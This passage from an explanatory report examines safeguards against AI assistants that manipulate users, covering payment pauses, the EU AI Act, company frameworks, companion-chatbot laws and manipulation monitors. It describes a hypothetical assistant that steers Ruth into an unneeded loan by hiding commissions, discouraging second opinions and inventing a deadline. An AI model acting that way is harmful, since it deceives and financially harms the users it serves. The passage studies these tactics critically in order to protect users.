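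The buttons may help people act on doubts they already have. But these participants had no relationship with the fraudster and knew that some requests might be fraudulent. Someone who has spent a month falling in love with a scammer may not have any doubts.

Some institutions can impose a delay. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. US brokerage rules let firms pause withdrawals when they suspect someone is exploiting an older customer, and require them to ask customers for the name of a trusted contact. Borrowers in the UK and EU can cancel many consumer loans within 14 days. These rules show that delays are practical, but they don't show how many people change their minds.

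A 72-hour hold would have outlasted the weekend in which Fiona lost her money. But time alone may not be enough, since the victims of Maurer's con men went home for their money and still came back with it. A delay will probably help most if the person uses it to talk to someone else. The right to withdraw would also be awkward for Ruth, because she would have to repay the £3,000 after spending half of it on the car and her credit card.

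The right pause depends on what the assistant does. An assistant that sells could show the full cost and offer a "decide later" button that keeps the same price. One that only advises has no payment to hold, but it could write a summary for the user to show someone else, as Ruth's honest assistant offered to do on day 4. One that can move money could prepare the transfer and have the bank ask the user to confirm it the next day.

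Someone other than the operator should control the pause, since an assistant selling loans could keep persuading Ruth during it. She could name her sister as a trusted contact when she installs the app. These measures are adapted from banking safeguards, and their effect on people using AI assistants is unknown.

### What the law and company rules cover

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use manipulative techniques or exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both bans apply only where significant harm occurs or is likely.

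If Ruth lived in the EU, her debts might count as an economic vulnerability and the unnecessary loan as significant harm. Daniel's sleep subscription almost certainly would not count as significant harm. The Act's introductory notes mention harms that accumulate over time, but say that lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. It is unclear how regulators would treat small losses spread across many people. For example, an app that talked 100,000 users into a £40 subscription they didn't need would take £4 million in total without seriously harming any one user.

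The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires their developers to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The definition of harmful manipulation concerns attempts to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, so it fits a propaganda campaign better than a budgeting app that manipulates its users.

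Company safety frameworks also focus on severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers harmful manipulation, and Akbulut and colleagues' experiments expand on results the company published under it. Anthropic also tests for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI removed mass manipulation from its framework in 2025. Anthropic's constitution comes closer to addressing everyday steering because it forbids operators from exploiting users' emotions, but it gives users no easy way to enforce that rule.

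In the United States, laws on companion chatbots focus mainly on suicide and on making clear that the companion is a machine. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. Every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. New York requires a similar safety procedure and regular reminders to all users that the companion is not human. A New York bill cited by Ibrahim and colleagues would bar AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors.

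The trials of AI labels suggest that such reminders do little to reduce an assistant's influence. California's law also excludes bots used only for customer service, so it would not cover many shopping assistants.

These AI-specific rules therefore mostly don't cover friendly steering that harms each user only slightly. Ordinary consumer law covers some of it. EU rules on unfair commercial practices, for example, ban false claims that an offer is about to end. This ban would cover the made-up deadline on day 12, but probably not the remark about Ruth's sister on day 4.

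Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest requiring operators of persuasive chatbots to disclose their intent and instructions, along the lines of EU rules on political advertising. An operator could misstate its purpose, so they argue that these disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

### Privacy, ignored warnings and colder assistants

To protect Ruth and Daniel, a monitor has to read about her debts and his divorce. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a model that anyone can download, so that a later version could run on the user's device. In their experiment, the model ran on a server, and with 70 billion parameters it would be too large for an ordinary phone. A smaller program could at least keep the running summary on the device.

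Who receives the alerts also matters. An operator has little reason to look for its own manipulation. A relative might be more concerned, but could misuse the alerts to control the user. Letting the user choose the monitor and decide whether anyone else receives its alerts reduces both risks, but leaves out people who don't think they need a monitor.

People learn to ignore warnings they see often, especially if most are false alarms. Research reviewed by Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggests that changing a warning's appearance slows this down, and that people are more likely to disregard a warning that interrupts a task. Smith and colleagues therefore made only the first notice compulsory and left the detailed explanations optional. Reserving strong warnings for risky requests, as the most effective banking app did, would also mean that users see fewer of them. None of the experiments with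 assistants lasted long enough to show whether people would still pay attention to warnings after months of use.

Warnings can also make a helpful assistant seem less friendly. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, people who saw the chatbot's instructions rated it about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale and thought less of the campaign behind it. An honest health service with a friendly chatbot might get the same reaction. A warm reply may make it easier for someone who is lonely or ashamed of being in debt to ask for help at all, and none of these trials measured what such people would lose if a warning made the assistant seem colder.

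Safeguards can protect users without making assistants colder. The sycophancy labels reduced trust without detectably making people feel less understood. A rule against hiding commissions or discouraging second opinions would have stopped much of what Ruth's assistant did, while still letting it tell her that writing down the figures took courage.
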